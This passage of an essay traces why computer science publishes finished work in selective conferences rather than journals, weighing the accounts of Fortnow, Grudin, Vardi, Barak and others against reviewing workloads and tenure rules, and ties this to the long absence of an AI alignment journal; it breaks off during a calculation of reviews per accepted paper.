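# Conference publishing in computer science and the long absence of an AI alignment journal

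## How computer science came to publish in conferences

In most sciences, researchers publish finished work in journals and use conferences to discuss work in progress. Computer scientists instead send finished papers to selective conferences, whose committees reject most of them, and for many papers the conference version is the last. Machine learning researchers, who work in the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, inherited this custom and also began posting their papers on the arXiv, a public online archive, often before anyone has reviewed them. AI alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, had no journal of its own until the Alignment Journal opened for submissions on 22 October 2026. The field could have gone so long without a journal because it was immature, or because alignment researchers picked up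 the habit of publishing in conferences from machine learning. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how the habit arose and what purposes it serves.

A register compiled by the Australian government in 2010 gives a rough measure of how unusual computer science is in its use of conferences. The register listed publication venues in every academic field and was used to assess the country's research. Vrettas and Sanderson (2015), in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, counted 1,952 conferences in it, of which 1,489, or 76%, belonged to computer science. Engineering came second with 12%. Computer science accounted for only 4% of the 20,712 journals. The 76% is probably somewhat too high, because the register seems to include many minor computer science conferences but mainly the best engineering ones. Computer science still accounted for 56% of the 414 conferences with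 the top grade.

### One paper at a conference

NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 4 May for registering an abstract and 6 May for uploading the full paper with all its supplementary material. Researchers who missed a deadline had to find another conference or wait a year. Submissions went, without their authors' names, to the program committee, the researchers whom the organizers appoint to review and select submissions for one edition of a conference. NeurIPS divides the committee into reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs.

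The reviewers had four weeks from 29 May to write their reports. The authors could read the reports on 22 July and had five days to respond. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued for another week without the authors, according to the calendar that NeurIPS gave its reviewers. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that area chairs' judgment about whether to accept or reject papers based on the reports largely determines the program. The authors learned the outcome on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline.

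The National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994) describes conference reviewing in detail. At the leading conferences of that time, a paper usually received four or five reviews, at least half of them from members of the program committee. (One edition of a computer architecture conference averaged 4.4 reviews for each of 209 submissions.) Reviewers asked above all whether the work was important and timely and whether others in the field would care about it. They had no time for a second round, so they often rejected a strong but flawed paper that a journal editor would have sent back for revision. Its authors then had to revise it and submit it elsewhere. Some committees reduced this problem by assigning a member to "shepherd" a promising but flawed paper, which meant passing the committee's demands on to the authors and reading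 the new version before publication. The organizers of a leading symposium on operating systems handled more than half of their papers this way.

After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version and present the work at the conference. In the 1990s, the talk typically lasted 20 to 30 minutes. The paper then appears in the proceedings, the published collection of the conference's accepted papers. Proceedings in computer science are usually archival, which means that the published version is the permanent version of record and the authors may not publish it again elsewhere.

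Acceptance publicly certifies that a paper has met the venue's standard. It also leads to the paper's distribution to readers, which does not require certification. Authors today rarely need the conference for distribution. NeurIPS lets them circulate a preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, usually on the arXiv, provided that they do not name the conference to which they have submitted it.

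The value of the certification depends on how hard it is to get, which computer scientists commonly judge by a venue's acceptance rate, the share of submissions it accepts. This is a crude measure, and the National Research Council's committee pointed out that a conference that accepts 30 of 100 papers may well be better than one that accepts 50 of 200, because a conference's quality depends on who submits.

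### The same paper at a journal

Journals generally have rolling submission, so authors can submit a paper on any day of the year. One such journal is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), where a paper goes first to an action editor, who recruits reviewers and leads the review. TMLR checks each submission for scope, anonymity and completeness before any reviewer sees it.

After reading the reports of the referees, or reviewers, a journal editor can accept the paper, reject it, or ask for minor or major revisions. Most editors send a paper back to at least some of the original referees after major revisions. The National Research Council's committee found that about half of the papers in two leading ACM journals had needed this second review. Journal referees also asked different questions from those of a program committee: whether the results were right, whether the weaknesses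 could be fixed, and what lasting value the paper would have. Journals set few limits on length, so authors could use an article to consolidate years of work on one project.

A leading conference set its submission deadline six or seven months before the meeting, while the leading journals took more than two years on average to publish a submission, mostly because referees were late. A journal rejection may not be final, though. When TMLR allows a rejected paper to be resubmitted, its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* require a new submission that links to the rejected one and describes the changes.

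### Fortnow's explanation

In *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up*, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) argued that the field should give up its habit of publishing in conferences, which he traced to the circumstances in which the field began. Universities built up computer science over the few decades after 1950. Unlike physicists or engineers, its researchers had no long publishing tradition to hold them back. They could travel by jet, so getting to a conference no longer took more time than the conference itself. Their results came fast enough that they wanted quick review and distribution. A conference with proceedings offered both, along with a live audience and a chance to meet everyone else in the field. Shamir (2010) similarly wrote in *The Effect of Conference Proceedings on the Scholarly Communication in Computer Science* that conference papers suited a fast-growing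 discipline before anyone could publish peer-reviewed work online.

According to Fortnow, conferences became selective later. The field grew so quickly in the 1980s that the major conferences no longer had room for most of the qualified papers. Program committees raised their standards and, among borderline papers, came to favor some research areas over others. Organizers founded specialized conferences for work that didn't fit in the older ones. By 2009, theoretical computer science alone had about a dozen conferences in the United States.

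### Grudin's explanation

Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher who had edited an ACM journal on human-computer interaction, gave much more weight to printing and sales. (The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is a professional society based in the United States.) Grudin (2010) wrote in *Conferences, Community, and Technology* that before the 1980s, organizers who wanted proceedings ready by the conference had to pay for editing and typesetting or reproduce typewritten pages with the figures pasted in. By the early 1980s, most computer scientists had text editors or word processors, so organizers could send out formatting instructions, leave most of the work to the authors and print the result as a paperback. From 1985 on, few if any major conferences in the field produced their proceedings after the event.

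Besides cheap printing, conference publishing needed wide distribution. The ACM, which ran many of the large conferences, printed far more copies of the proceedings than there were attendees and began selling the surplus to libraries. It kept selling copies by mail, at very low prices, for years afterwards. Some of its special interest groups, the society's subdivisions for particular research topics, also sent the proceedings to all their members. Anyone could now obtain an old conference paper, some fifteen years before the ACM opened its Digital Library in 1997. Scientists had invented journals to circulate results widely and keep a record of them, and conference papers now did both.

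Grudin acknowledged that libraries were slow to buy conference proceedings, and in 1994 the National Research Council's committee still found that many libraries held incomplete runs or none at all. For most of this period, then, a conference paper was "archived" in the sense that a reader could send off for it cheaply, though libraries often did not have it.

Once conference papers remained available long after the meeting, several groups had reasons to want better ones. The ACM needed to sell proceedings to librarians, who preferred thin volumes. Authors took more care over papers they expected colleagues to read years later. Some organizers preferred small meetings and did not want to split the audience between parallel sessions, so they rejected more papers as submissions rose.

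Grudin reported acceptance rates for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The rate was 45% at the 1982 meeting from which CHI grew. Over CHI's first 13 years, the median was 27% and the maximum 39%. Over the next 13, the median was 22% and the rate never went above 25%, with three consecutive years at 15% or 16%. Grudin linked the 25% ceiling to university politics, since computer scientists were persuading colleagues in other departments to give weight to papers from very selective conferences, and one in four was a convenient cutoff.

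These numbers show how selective one conference became, but they are consistent with both explanations. Growing submissions for a limited number of slots, which is Fortnow's explanation, would lower the acceptance rate, and so would a desire for better proceedings. Grudin reported no submission counts that would separate the two causes.

The last step in Grudin's account is the move from conference to journal. Fortnow says little about this move except that authors lack an incentive to make it. In the 1980s the ACM and the IEEE, the large American society of electrical engineers, allowed authors to republish a conference paper as a journal article. Journal editors usually wanted additional material, but they accepted many excellent papers with almost no changes or none at all. Both societies dropped this policy in the late 1980s, according to *Journal-Conference Interaction and the Competitive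 Exclusion Principle* (Grudin, 2013). Proceedings were by then widely available, so printing a paper again looked like a needless expense and even self-plagiarism. Editors and reviewers then asked for increasing amounts of new material. Some would not accept a merger of two related conference papers and insisted on previously unpublished data.

The better a conference paper was, the harder its authors found it to add enough new material for a journal version. Many stopped trying. While Grudin was editor, from 1997 to 2003, senior colleagues often told him that they considered journals irrelevant.

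### The comparison with other places and other sciences

Grudin concluded from comparisons with other regions and fields that rapid turnaround was not the fundamental reason for the American shift to conferences. Computer science was as new and moved as fast in Europe and Asia as in North America, but researchers there continued to treat journals as the main place for finished work. Grudin saw some European countries begin to give real credit to selective conference papers only around 2010. Physics and neuroscience are also competitive and change quickly, but they did not shift to conference publishing either. A friend of Grudin's went to the annual neuroscience conference, which had 15,000 presentations and 30,000 participants, to find out what was happening, but looked to journals for quality.

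This is persuasive against the simplest version of Fortnow's account, in which speed alone explains conference publishing. Physics is a weaker test of the full version, because physicists had a long journal tradition and computer scientists, in his account, had none. Europe and Asia are harder cases for him, because the field was also young there and jet travel was available.

Grudin thinks Europe and Asia lacked a society that kept selling proceedings cheaply after the event. The technology was available, and the organizers of a 1984 London conference on human-computer interaction had a two-volume paperback ready on site. But an author in Europe who wanted people to find a paper later had to go on to publish it in a journal. This is consistent with a shift in the leading American journals in human-computer interaction, which once printed mostly American authors and came to print mostly foreign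 ones.

However, the continents differed in other ways, and Grudin offered the comparison as a logical argument, leaving out the correlational data for lack of space. Promotion criteria are an obvious alternative explanation. In *A quantitative evaluation of the relative status of journal and conference publications* (2010), Freyne, Coyle and colleagues, who worked in Ireland, treated the high standing of conferences among computer scientists as a serious practical problem because journal articles mattered so much for promotion. If committees in Dublin or Tokyo counted only journals, computer scientists there would have kept writing for journals even if they could buy proceedings cheaply.

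Electrical engineering is a closer comparison, since it shares a country and a professional society, the IEEE, with American computing. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021) is an undergraduate history thesis that tests the common account of the 1980s against archives and interviews. It notes that only four of the 50 highest-ranked venues in electrical engineering in 2019 were conference proceedings, and that two of those four also counted as computer science. A former employee of the IEEE Computer Society recalled that it had pushed sales of its proceedings harder than the rest of the IEEE did. Grudin's explanation would predict this, though the claim rests on one person's memory.

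The dates are a greater problem for Grudin, because computing conferences were already reviewing full papers and offering old proceedings for sale before word processors were common. Bouma-Sims found that the Joint Computer Conferences, then the largest computing meetings in the United States, offered back copies of their proceedings by 1963 and had committees reviewing full papers by the autumn of 1966. A 1966 paper on the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for breaking a signal down into its frequencies, appeared only in those proceedings, yet at least 26 papers in ACM or IEEE journals cited it within three years. By 1973 the IEEE Computer Society was advertising a catalog of proceedings that went back to 1967.

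Many of the early authors worked for companies such as IBM, and Bouma-Sims suggested that they cared less than professors did about journal prestige. A shortage of journal space also contributed. In the 1970s, accepted papers waited more than a year to appear in *Communications of the ACM*, one of the ACM's two main journals. A special interest group could form one year and hold a conference the next, but starting a journal took longer. The ACM asked its members in 1969 how to relieve the pressure and launched the first of its specialized journals in 1975. A research area might therefore have had a conference for years before it had a journal.

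Bouma-Sims also interviewed eight professors who had received their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. Most remembered conferences as important from the start of their careers, but one artificial intelligence researcher recalled a definite move from journals to conferences during the 1980s. None mentioned word processing or cheaper printing. This is weak evidence that these didn't matter, because the sample is small and students had no reason to ask how proceedings were paid for. In dblp, a large computer science bibliography, conference papers were nearly as numerous as journal papers in 1986 and outnumbered them in 1988, though dblp's coverage of early conferences is patchy.

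Bouma-Sims concluded that the cause was path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shaped later ones even after the reasons for them had gone. That seems right but incomplete, and it is compatible with both older accounts. The circumstances Fortnow described help explain why computing had serious conferences so early. The sale of proceedings, which began earlier than Grudin supposed and not only at the ACM, made it safe for authors to publish only at a conference. When the field grew in the 1980s, most new work went to conferences because they were already established, and rules against republication made it hard to leave them. Of these causes, the sale of proceedings has the best support from the comparisons with Europe and with electrical engineering. No one has yet measured how much each contributed.

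### The 1999 memo

American computer scientists who published mainly in conferences could run into trouble when they came up for tenure, because professors from other departments judged them by their journal articles. The National Research Council's committee had surveyed university researchers who build and test computer systems. A substantial majority preferred conferences for achieving the greatest intellectual impact, mainly because they were quick. A large majority also thought journals were much more effective for winning recognition from the university. Only a few believed that one kind of venue served both purposes.

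In August 1999 the board of the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in North America, approved *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman. They told universities that they would ignore significant evidence of achievement if they considered only journal articles. They asked evaluators to credit papers from carefully reviewed conferences, and software, chips and other things researchers build, and to rely on letters from knowledgeable peers to judge a candidate's impact.

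They argued that conferences got work into print sooner, let researchers present it in public, and gave each paper four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal. They conceded that conference authors had tight page limits and little time to polish, but concluded that "in those dimensions that count most, conferences are superior."

The web copy of Fortnow's article misquotes the memo's figures for time to print as "7 months vs. 12 years". The original has "7 months vs 1-2 years", both on the Computing Research Association's site and in the version that Computing Research News (1999) printed that September, so the hyphen must have been lost in copying. The correct figure, if anything, understates the delay at journals, since the National Research Council report on which the memo drew put the average at the leading ones above two years.

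Patterson, Snyder and Ullman limited their preference for conferences to experimental work. They wrote that theorists had a long tradition of completing and extending their conference papers for journals, and that universities could judge theorists more easily by the usual standards. That tradition seems to have weakened. A theorist told Bouma-Sims that colleagues at business meetings used to complain about conference papers that never reached a journal, but that no one does anymore.

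The memo mostly endorsed an existing practice. Grudin observed that American computer scientists had been turning to selective conferences since the 1980s, and by the end of the 1990s top universities were hiring new professors who had published no journal articles. But the memo gave department heads a document to show skeptical deans. Meyer and colleagues (2009), in *Research Evaluation for Computer Science*, credited it with reducing the risk that American careers would depend on unsuitable measures, while computer scientists in many other countries still had to explain their field's habits to each new committee. The association's later guidance, the Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), places more emphasis on differences within computing and asks that tenure and promotion files openly describe the standards of the candidate's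 own subdiscipline.

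## The case for moving computer science to journals

In *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research* (May 2009), Moshe Vardi, the editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, asked why computing was, as far as he knew, the only science to publish mainly in conferences. He thought program committees worked under so much pressure that their reviewing did "not rise to the level of careful refereeing." Computer scientists expected careful refereeing to happen later, at journals, but only a small fraction of conference papers ever went on to a journal. He also thought speed no longer justified relying on conferences. Physicists got their results out quickly by posting preprints on the arXiv, and the journal *Science* typically reached a decision in two months, faster than a computing conference.

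Computer scientists commenting on a blog post that excerpted the letter disagreed about how thorough conference reviewing is. Several said that reviews in their areas were strict and as thorough as any journal's. An anonymous theorist strongly objected that at STOC and FOCS, the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, reviewers had no time to check a long proof, so they went by the author's reputation and whether the argument sounded plausible. The theorist knew of half a dozen seriously mistaken papers that their authors still listed on their CVs without a warning. These are anecdotes, but both sides could be right. The theorist allowed that conferences may work better in less mathematical areas, where a reviewer can evaluate a paper quickly.

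### Fortnow's argument

In an article that August, Lance Fortnow took up Vardi's question and proposed a program for reform. He began with the purposes of conferences, which are to rate papers and researchers, spread new results, let people network, gossip and recruit, and give a community somewhere to argue about its controversies. He argued that in computer science, rating had become the main purpose and had crowded out the others. Departments judged job candidates first by which conferences had published them and how often.

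As computer science grew, specialized conferences multiplied and divided the field. Most researchers lacked the time or money to attend a conference where they had no paper, so each one drew few people besides its own authors. Results, gossip and recruiting therefore reached only a small part of the community. Fortnow complained that conferences had taken over the role of journals and that nothing was left to bring the community together.

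He also thought committees rated papers badly. They nearly always accepted the great papers and mostly rejected the worst, but their choices among the solid papers were often rather arbitrary. Senior scientists could not serve on so many committees, so less experienced people made many of the decisions. Few members, if any, could judge a specialized result, and those who could usually knew its authors. Committees and authors had little or no discussion, so a simple misunderstanding could get a paper rejected.

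Committees settled the hardest cases by consensus, which Fortnow thought favored safe, technical, incremental papers over ones that tried a new model or direction. This is plausible because one doubter can block a consensus, and unfamiliar ideas are more likely to raise doubts. Dino Mandrioli, of the Politecnico di Milano, later made much the same argument in *ERCIM News*. He granted that journals can make the same mistake, but thought they made it less often because editors can choose reviewers carefully, authors can reply to reviewers, and everyone has more time.

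The last part of the argument was that authors submitted to meet deadlines, whether or not the research was ready, and that many wrote "least-publishable units" with just enough in them to be accepted. Mandrioli, who also blamed conference page limits, called the results "ε-papers," after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. When Fortnow announced his article on his blog, Computational Complexity, in *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up* (2009), a reader asked why he blamed conferences for a pressure to publish that every academic field seems to suffer from. The question is fair, because any employer who counts papers will encourage people to divide their work into small ones wherever they publish, although the rush to meet deadlines is a conference problem.

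Fortnow wanted conferences to leave the quick distribution of papers to online archives and the building of reputations to journals. Conferences would meet less often, accept every reasonable paper for presentation and publish no proceedings. No central organization was strong enough to impose this, so he called on several bodies to act. He wanted the Computing Research Association to issue a new statement replacing the preference for conferences in its 1999 memo, so that department chairs and deans would base hiring and promotion more on journal articles. He wanted the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to let their subgroups restructure or close conferences, even if the societies lost money at first. Most importantly, he thought, the leaders of the major conferences had to move first.

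A graduate student commenting on the blog wrote that students could usually get money from an advisor's grant or a travel award to attend a conference that had accepted their paper, but asked who would pay for them to go and socialize. Another commenter answered that departments would gladly support one cheap annual meeting of the kind mathematicians hold. A third replied that their own department had no money for such meetings.

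### The Gödel Prize

The most concrete evidence in Fortnow's article concerns the Gödel Prize, which honors outstanding journal papers in theoretical computer science. He wrote that the top theory conferences had initially rejected or never published nearly half of the winning papers. The first commenter on his blog asked where the figure came from, pointing out that anyone could check which papers had never appeared at those conferences but not which ones the conferences had rejected. Nobody supplied a source in any of the 119 comments.

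Even if the figure is right, it combines papers with quite different histories. Some that never appeared at a top conference may never have been submitted to one, and some that were "initially rejected" may have been accepted the following year. Repeated rejections from STOC and FOCS delayed the paper in which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, but STOC published it in 1985, and it later shared the first Gödel Prize.

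The bigger problem is that the figure has no baseline for comparison. Suppose the top theory conferences reject 70% of submissions. If they rejected or missed fewer than half of the future prizewinners, then those papers did better than the average submission, and the committees were recognizing quality to some degree. Showing that committees are biased against new ideas would require comparing innovative papers with conventional ones of similar merit. Showing that journals would do better would require knowing how often they rejected the same papers, and Fortnow gave no figures for that.

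The prize also draws on an unrepresentative sample. Paul Beame, commenting on Computational Complexity's *Vardi* (2009), recalled that its founders had meant it in large part as a reward for publishing in journals. An important paper that STOC accepted on first submission could not win if it never appeared in a journal. Leaving out such papers makes the conferences look worse than they were, but the sample also leaves out good papers that were abandoned after a rejection, which makes the conferences look better. The selection committee's tastes also affect the sample. A commenter on *great papers in theory* (2009) complained that the prize had almost never gone to work in one of the two broad areas it was supposed to cover.

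A blogger at Computational Complexity (2010) tried to get beyond anecdote by asking readers for innovative papers that STOC or FOCS had accepted as well as ones they had rejected. That is the right kind of comparison, but a list of papers that readers happen to remember could not settle whether the two conferences shut out new directions. The belief that they did had already helped motivate theorists to found another conference, ICS.

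### Overloaded committees

In *Program Committee Overload in Systems* (2009), Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, who worked on computer systems such as operating systems and networks, described how reviewing had deteriorated. They blamed the growth in submissions only partly on the growth of the field. They argued that once conference papers could earn a promotion, researchers split the same work into more 12-page papers, each of which repeated the background and had fewer new ideas.

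Authors also no longer had reason to hold back unfinished work. At the top systems conferences, the whole committee had once read every submission and seen its authors' names, so sending in half-finished work could damage a reputation. By 2009 the committees no longer saw the names, and they sent every author detailed reviews. Rejection therefore did authors virtually no harm, and they could submit a rough draft, use the reviews to improve it, and resubmit until a committee accepted it.

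The committees coped by adding members, giving each one fewer papers, and sending papers to outsiders, some of them new doctoral students. Birman and Schneider asked what a "clear accept" could mean from someone who had read two or three of 200 submissions. Committee members looked for flaws because that was the quickest way to shorten the list, so modest papers with no obvious faults beat ambitious ones that needed repair. Senior researchers had joined committees largely to discuss new directions, and there was now less of that discussion. Birman and Schneider described "a sort of death spiral": senior researchers began to stay away, serving carried less prestige, and good people became even harder to recruit.

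They wrote from experience, gave no submission counts, and declined to speculate about areas they didn't know. But *Decision by Vetocracy* (2009), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, made a similar diagnosis the same year. It argued that researchers were getting annoyingly bad reviews because the demand for reviews was growing faster than the supply of experienced reviewers.

Birman and Schneider wanted the pendulum to "swing back a bit" toward journals, which was much less than Fortnow wanted. They suggested that committees stop writing detailed reviews for the bottom two-thirds of submissions, so that authors would gain less by sending in unfinished work. Early results would go to workshops, and authors could still publish a definitive journal article after a workshop talk or conference paper.

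Filippo Menczer, the program chair of an ACM conference on hypertext, went further than any of them. In CNetS's *Abolish Conference Proceedings* (2009), he proposed sending all papers to journals. He thought that without proceedings, the labor spent on conference reviewing would shift to journals and make them faster and more rigorous. Referees who asked for changes could also check whether authors had made them. Conferences could invite talks on the best papers of the previous year. After writing the letter, Menczer learned that the organizers of VLDB, a leading database conference, were already planning to turn its proceedings into a journal.

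Donald Geman had called for abolishing conference papers two years earlier, in *Ten Reasons Why Conference Papers Should Be Abolished* (2007). He half-seriously suggested limiting everyone to twenty papers in a lifetime, so that people would think before publishing one and might look forward to a colleague's ninth. He said that he had submitted a few dozen conference papers himself, mostly at the urging of students and collaborators, and that he could well understand why they wanted to.

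### Whose fault is a slow journal?

Jano van Hemert wrote to *Communications of the ACM* that "for CS to grow up, CS journals must grow up first." He said most of them took at least a year to accept or reject a paper, while editors in other fields decided in weeks and sometimes days. This is a serious objection to Fortnow's plan, because a doctoral student who needs a job next spring cannot wait two years for a decision.

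Vardi replied in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* (2010). He had seen no hard data comparing computing with other fields, but he accepted that its journals were slow. Accepted papers could wait up to two years for space in a printed issue, and electronic publishing could remove most of that delay. Vardi attributed the rest to editors and referees, writing, "In other words, it is us." The same people met their deadlines on program committees but let journal papers wait because they took journals less seriously.

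Later evidence mostly supports him on the facts. The blog post *Can we improve the journal review process in computer science?* (2014) reports that many junior and mid-career researchers generally declined journal reviews, yet would rarely refuse a place on a top program committee, which took ten times as much work. The blogger thought committee work gave reviewers more in return, because they debate papers with colleagues and help decide which to accept, while a journal referee sends a recommendation to an editor and has no further say. If so, appeals to conscience will do little, and journals would have to give referees a larger part in the decision.

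Peter Denning, a former president of the ACM, wrote in a 2010 letter, *Roots of Publication Delay*, that earlier studies of ACM journals had found that authors caused much of the delay by taking a long time over their revisions. One study calculated that an average paper needed four referees, so someone who published three papers a year owed twelve reviews. Most researchers, Denning wrote, complained if they had to do half that many. In 1983 the ACM sent people to find out why *Science* was so fast. *Science*'s editors telephoned possible reviewers until three agreed to report within two weeks, then sent them the manuscript by courier. The ACM's executive committee decided it could not afford to do the same.

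Faster reviewing might not have been enough to draw researchers to journals. Birman and Schneider noted that a leading systems journal, *ACM Transactions on Computer Systems*, had cut its reviewing delays, but researchers were still reluctant to submit to it. This is only one journal, but it counts against van Hemert's view that better journals had to come first. Authors wanted the prestige and audience that conferences offered. It also makes Vardi's remedy look harder than he implied, since referees would have to work faster for journals that their colleagues didn't yet value.

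In another letter in the same column, Angelos Keromytis questioned whether journals were fairer. He pointed out that conferences replace their committees often, so the biases of a few people can't shape a conference for long, while journal editors stay for years. He acknowledged that this stability might make journals more coherent and less prone to fads.

### "Zero impact"

A decade later, Vardi wrote in *Publish and Perish* (2020) that many people had read his columns, including one on arbitrary committee decisions, and that the response had been generally positive. But he conceded that they had had "zero impact" on how computer scientists published.

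Vardi now thought he had overlooked predictability. Conferences announce their dates in advance and keep to them, while journals generally do not. That might explain why authors stayed away from the faster systems journal, because even a shorter average wait doesn't give them a date to plan around. He added that the predictability was partly an illusion, because authors know when they will get a decision but not when they will get an acceptance. A good paper can go from one conference to the next, meeting new reviewers with new demands each time. He recommended that all conferences let authors revise a paper and have it reviewed again within the same cycle, as some already did.

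Vardi's failure is evidence of how strong the habit is. He edited the ACM's best-known magazine and most of the replies agreed with him, but researchers kept submitting to conferences. Any researcher who moved to journals before the others did would have taken a risk. A community that grew up inside computing could therefore go without a journal for a long time even if many of its members wanted one.

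The 2020 column added an environmental argument. Vardi described a computing conference as "a journal that meets in a hotel," since each accepted paper requires at least one author to travel, sometimes halfway around the world. He had flown more than two million miles in twenty years. He estimated that the average participant accounted for about one ton of carbon dioxide per conference, and that the whole conference system added tens of thousands of tons a year. He asked the ACM to let authors who would have to fly present by video instead, for a lower fee, which would also help people with disabilities or family obligations.

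This is a good argument against compulsory travel but a weak one for journals, because a conference can let authors present by video and still keep its deadline, program committee and proceedings. A linguistics professor at a California State University campus, with almost no research funding, had already complained about the cost of travel in a 2009 letter to a computational linguistics journal. In *Letter to the Editor*, the professor wrote that the field's reliance on conference papers shut out people who could not afford the trips, and asked for journal papers to be the main way to report finished research. Cheap remote presentation would have solved much of the problem.

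### The critics in 2026

AI has made the old complaint about too many thin papers more urgent. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write them up, and harder to tell what an author contributed. But he said the underlying problem began before AI, when students and young professors were already publishing many papers just good enough for some conference. He quoted a saying his co-blogger had heard, "Deans can't read but they can count," and added that computer scientists too often count as well.

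He recommended hiring guidelines that a group of theory faculty had drawn up. Under these guidelines, departments would consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for instance by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

In 2009 Fortnow wanted journals to replace conferences as the way to rate researchers. Under these guidelines the hiring department does more of the rating itself by reading candidates' work, and it doesn't matter whether the three works appeared in a journal or at a conference. The proposal targets the incentive to split up research, because a fourth recent paper doesn't help the candidate. But it depends on people doing the reading. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each candidate to upload a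 single paper, and he is not sure that it was always read.

Parts of Europe already work in a similar way. Sophie Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main Dutch and German funding agencies judge applicants on the few publications they may attach, and that Britain applies the same principle when it evaluates its universities. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Outside Europe, New York University asks in *JOB OPENINGS* that applicants for a computer science post with a recommended deadline of 15 December 2026 submit their three most significant publications, pieces of software or other research products.

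Conference organizers are now adopting some rules that resemble what the critics asked for. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), STOC 2027 limits each author to five submissions, a milder version of Geman's cap. It also no longer hides authors' names, which restores the risk to reputation that Birman and Schneider thought had once kept immature work away. Every paper must be on the arXiv before the deadline, and one of its authors must explain it in a 20-to-30-minute video. Fortnow approved of removing anonymity but worried that the five-paper limit could hurt students with very active advisors and that the videos could count against non-native English speakers.

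## The case for keeping conferences, and the load they carry in 2026

In *Computer Science should stay young*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak (2016) replied to Vardi and Fortnow that many of their complaints about conferences apply equally to any system of peer review. Reviewers make mistakes everywhere, and researchers write too many papers for anyone to review each one as carefully as it deserves. Barak wanted to get the most out of the reviewing people are willing to do, and thought conferences did this better than journals.

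His argument fits a theory conference with several hundred submissions better than a machine learning conference with tens of thousands. Submissions to both kinds of conference rose sharply in 2026, and organizers attributed much of the rise to AI tools.

### Talks, deadlines and new judges

Barak found that, at least in theoretical computer science, he could get the main ideas of a piece of work much better from a talk than from the paper. Readers need the paper for the details, but most only want the main ideas. He also thought computer scientists gave better talks, on average, than researchers in many journal-based fields, because they were used to presenting their work at conferences first.

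This is a good reason to hold talks, but it does not show that the conference should also select and publish the papers. Fortnow's reformed conferences would have had talks too. The argument is also weaker in machine learning, where most authors never give a talk. At ICML, one of the field's three major conferences along with NeurIPS and ICLR, authors present their accepted papers as posters and only the most outstanding papers get a talk, according to the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*. ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026. Giving each a 20-minute talk would have taken 2,184 hours, or about 45 rooms in use eight hours a day for all six days of the meeting.

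Barak's argument about deadlines draws on his experience as an editor of the *Journal of the ACM* and as program chair of FOCS. As an editor, he spent a lot of time on every submission chasing possible reviewers. At that rate, he would have needed decades to process the papers he handled in six months as program chair. A program chair lines up the reviewers before the papers arrive, so nobody has to find willing reviewers for each paper separately.

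Barak also liked that conferences usually replace their committees with every edition. Keromytis had already cited bias as a reason for this turnover. Barak added that committees often include postdocs and junior professors who know the latest research closely, while journal editors are older and stay longer. He doubted that a journal could get the same benefit by rotating its board, because junior reviewers lack the experience to judge a paper in isolation. On a conference committee, they can compare the papers in a batch and learn from the discussions. Two NeurIPS committees once reviewed the same papers as an experiment and often disagreed. This made Barak more attached to rotation, since a paper that one committee dislikes will soon get a different one.

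Comparing papers in a batch works best when each judge sees much of it. At FOCS, a committee can argue over the borderline papers together. An ICML reviewer reads a handful of papers out of more than 24,000 and never meets most of the other reviewers. Birman and Schneider doubted verdicts from people who had read only a few submissions, and their doubts apply even more strongly at ICML.

Barak conceded that attending conferences takes time and money. He thought papers at the lower-ranked ones, where many people come only because they have a paper to present, might be better off in a journal. He also thought journals were better at checking that a paper was correct and complete, while conferences were better at picking out work of broad interest. His favorite arrangement was for a journal to automatically accept papers from certain conferences and go straight to revising them, so that its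 referees would not have to judge their importance again. The referees could concentrate on errors and presentation, a more objective task that students could help with. In many cases, the referees could put their names to their work and get credit for it in print.

### Hours per paper

Vardi had complained that committees review under too much pressure. Barak replied that if researchers write X papers a year and are willing to spend Y hours in total reviewing them, each paper gets Y/X hours on average, whether a program committee or a journal editor assigns the work. He had never heard reviewers say that the conference schedule kept them from spending as much of their time refereeing as they wanted, so he did not expect Y to rise, or reviews to improve, if computer science moved to journals.

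This is a strong argument against expecting more careful reviewing simply because the venue is a journal. Y might even fall, since many researchers turn down journal reviews more readily than committee work.

But the average leaves out how much a reviewer gets done in an hour. A journal referee checking a revision already knows the paper, while a paper rejected by one conference goes to new reviewers at the next. Suppose a first reading takes five hours and checking a revision takes two. Four referees who request one revision and then accept the paper spend 28 hours on it. If four reviewers reject the same paper at one conference and four others accept it at the next, they spend 40. These numbers are invented, but reviewers do extra work whenever authors resubmit a paper that a journal would have sent back for revision.

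Barak also treated X as given. Fortnow thought that deadlines made people write papers, and Birman and Schneider thought that free, detailed reviews encouraged people to submit unfinished ones. If they were right, a change of venue could lower X. Barak came close to this view when he wrote that posting minor results online did no harm and that the only problem was the drain on resources from peer-reviewing them.

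### What rejection costs

Suppose conferences have an acceptance rate of *a*, and authors resubmit every rejected paper until it is accepted, with the same chance each time. The probability that a paper gets in on the *n*th attempt is *a*(1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1), and the average number of attempts is 1/*a*. If each round takes four reviews, a 25% acceptance rate means an average of four rounds and 16 reviews for each accepted paper. A 50% rate reduces the average to two rounds and 8 reviews.

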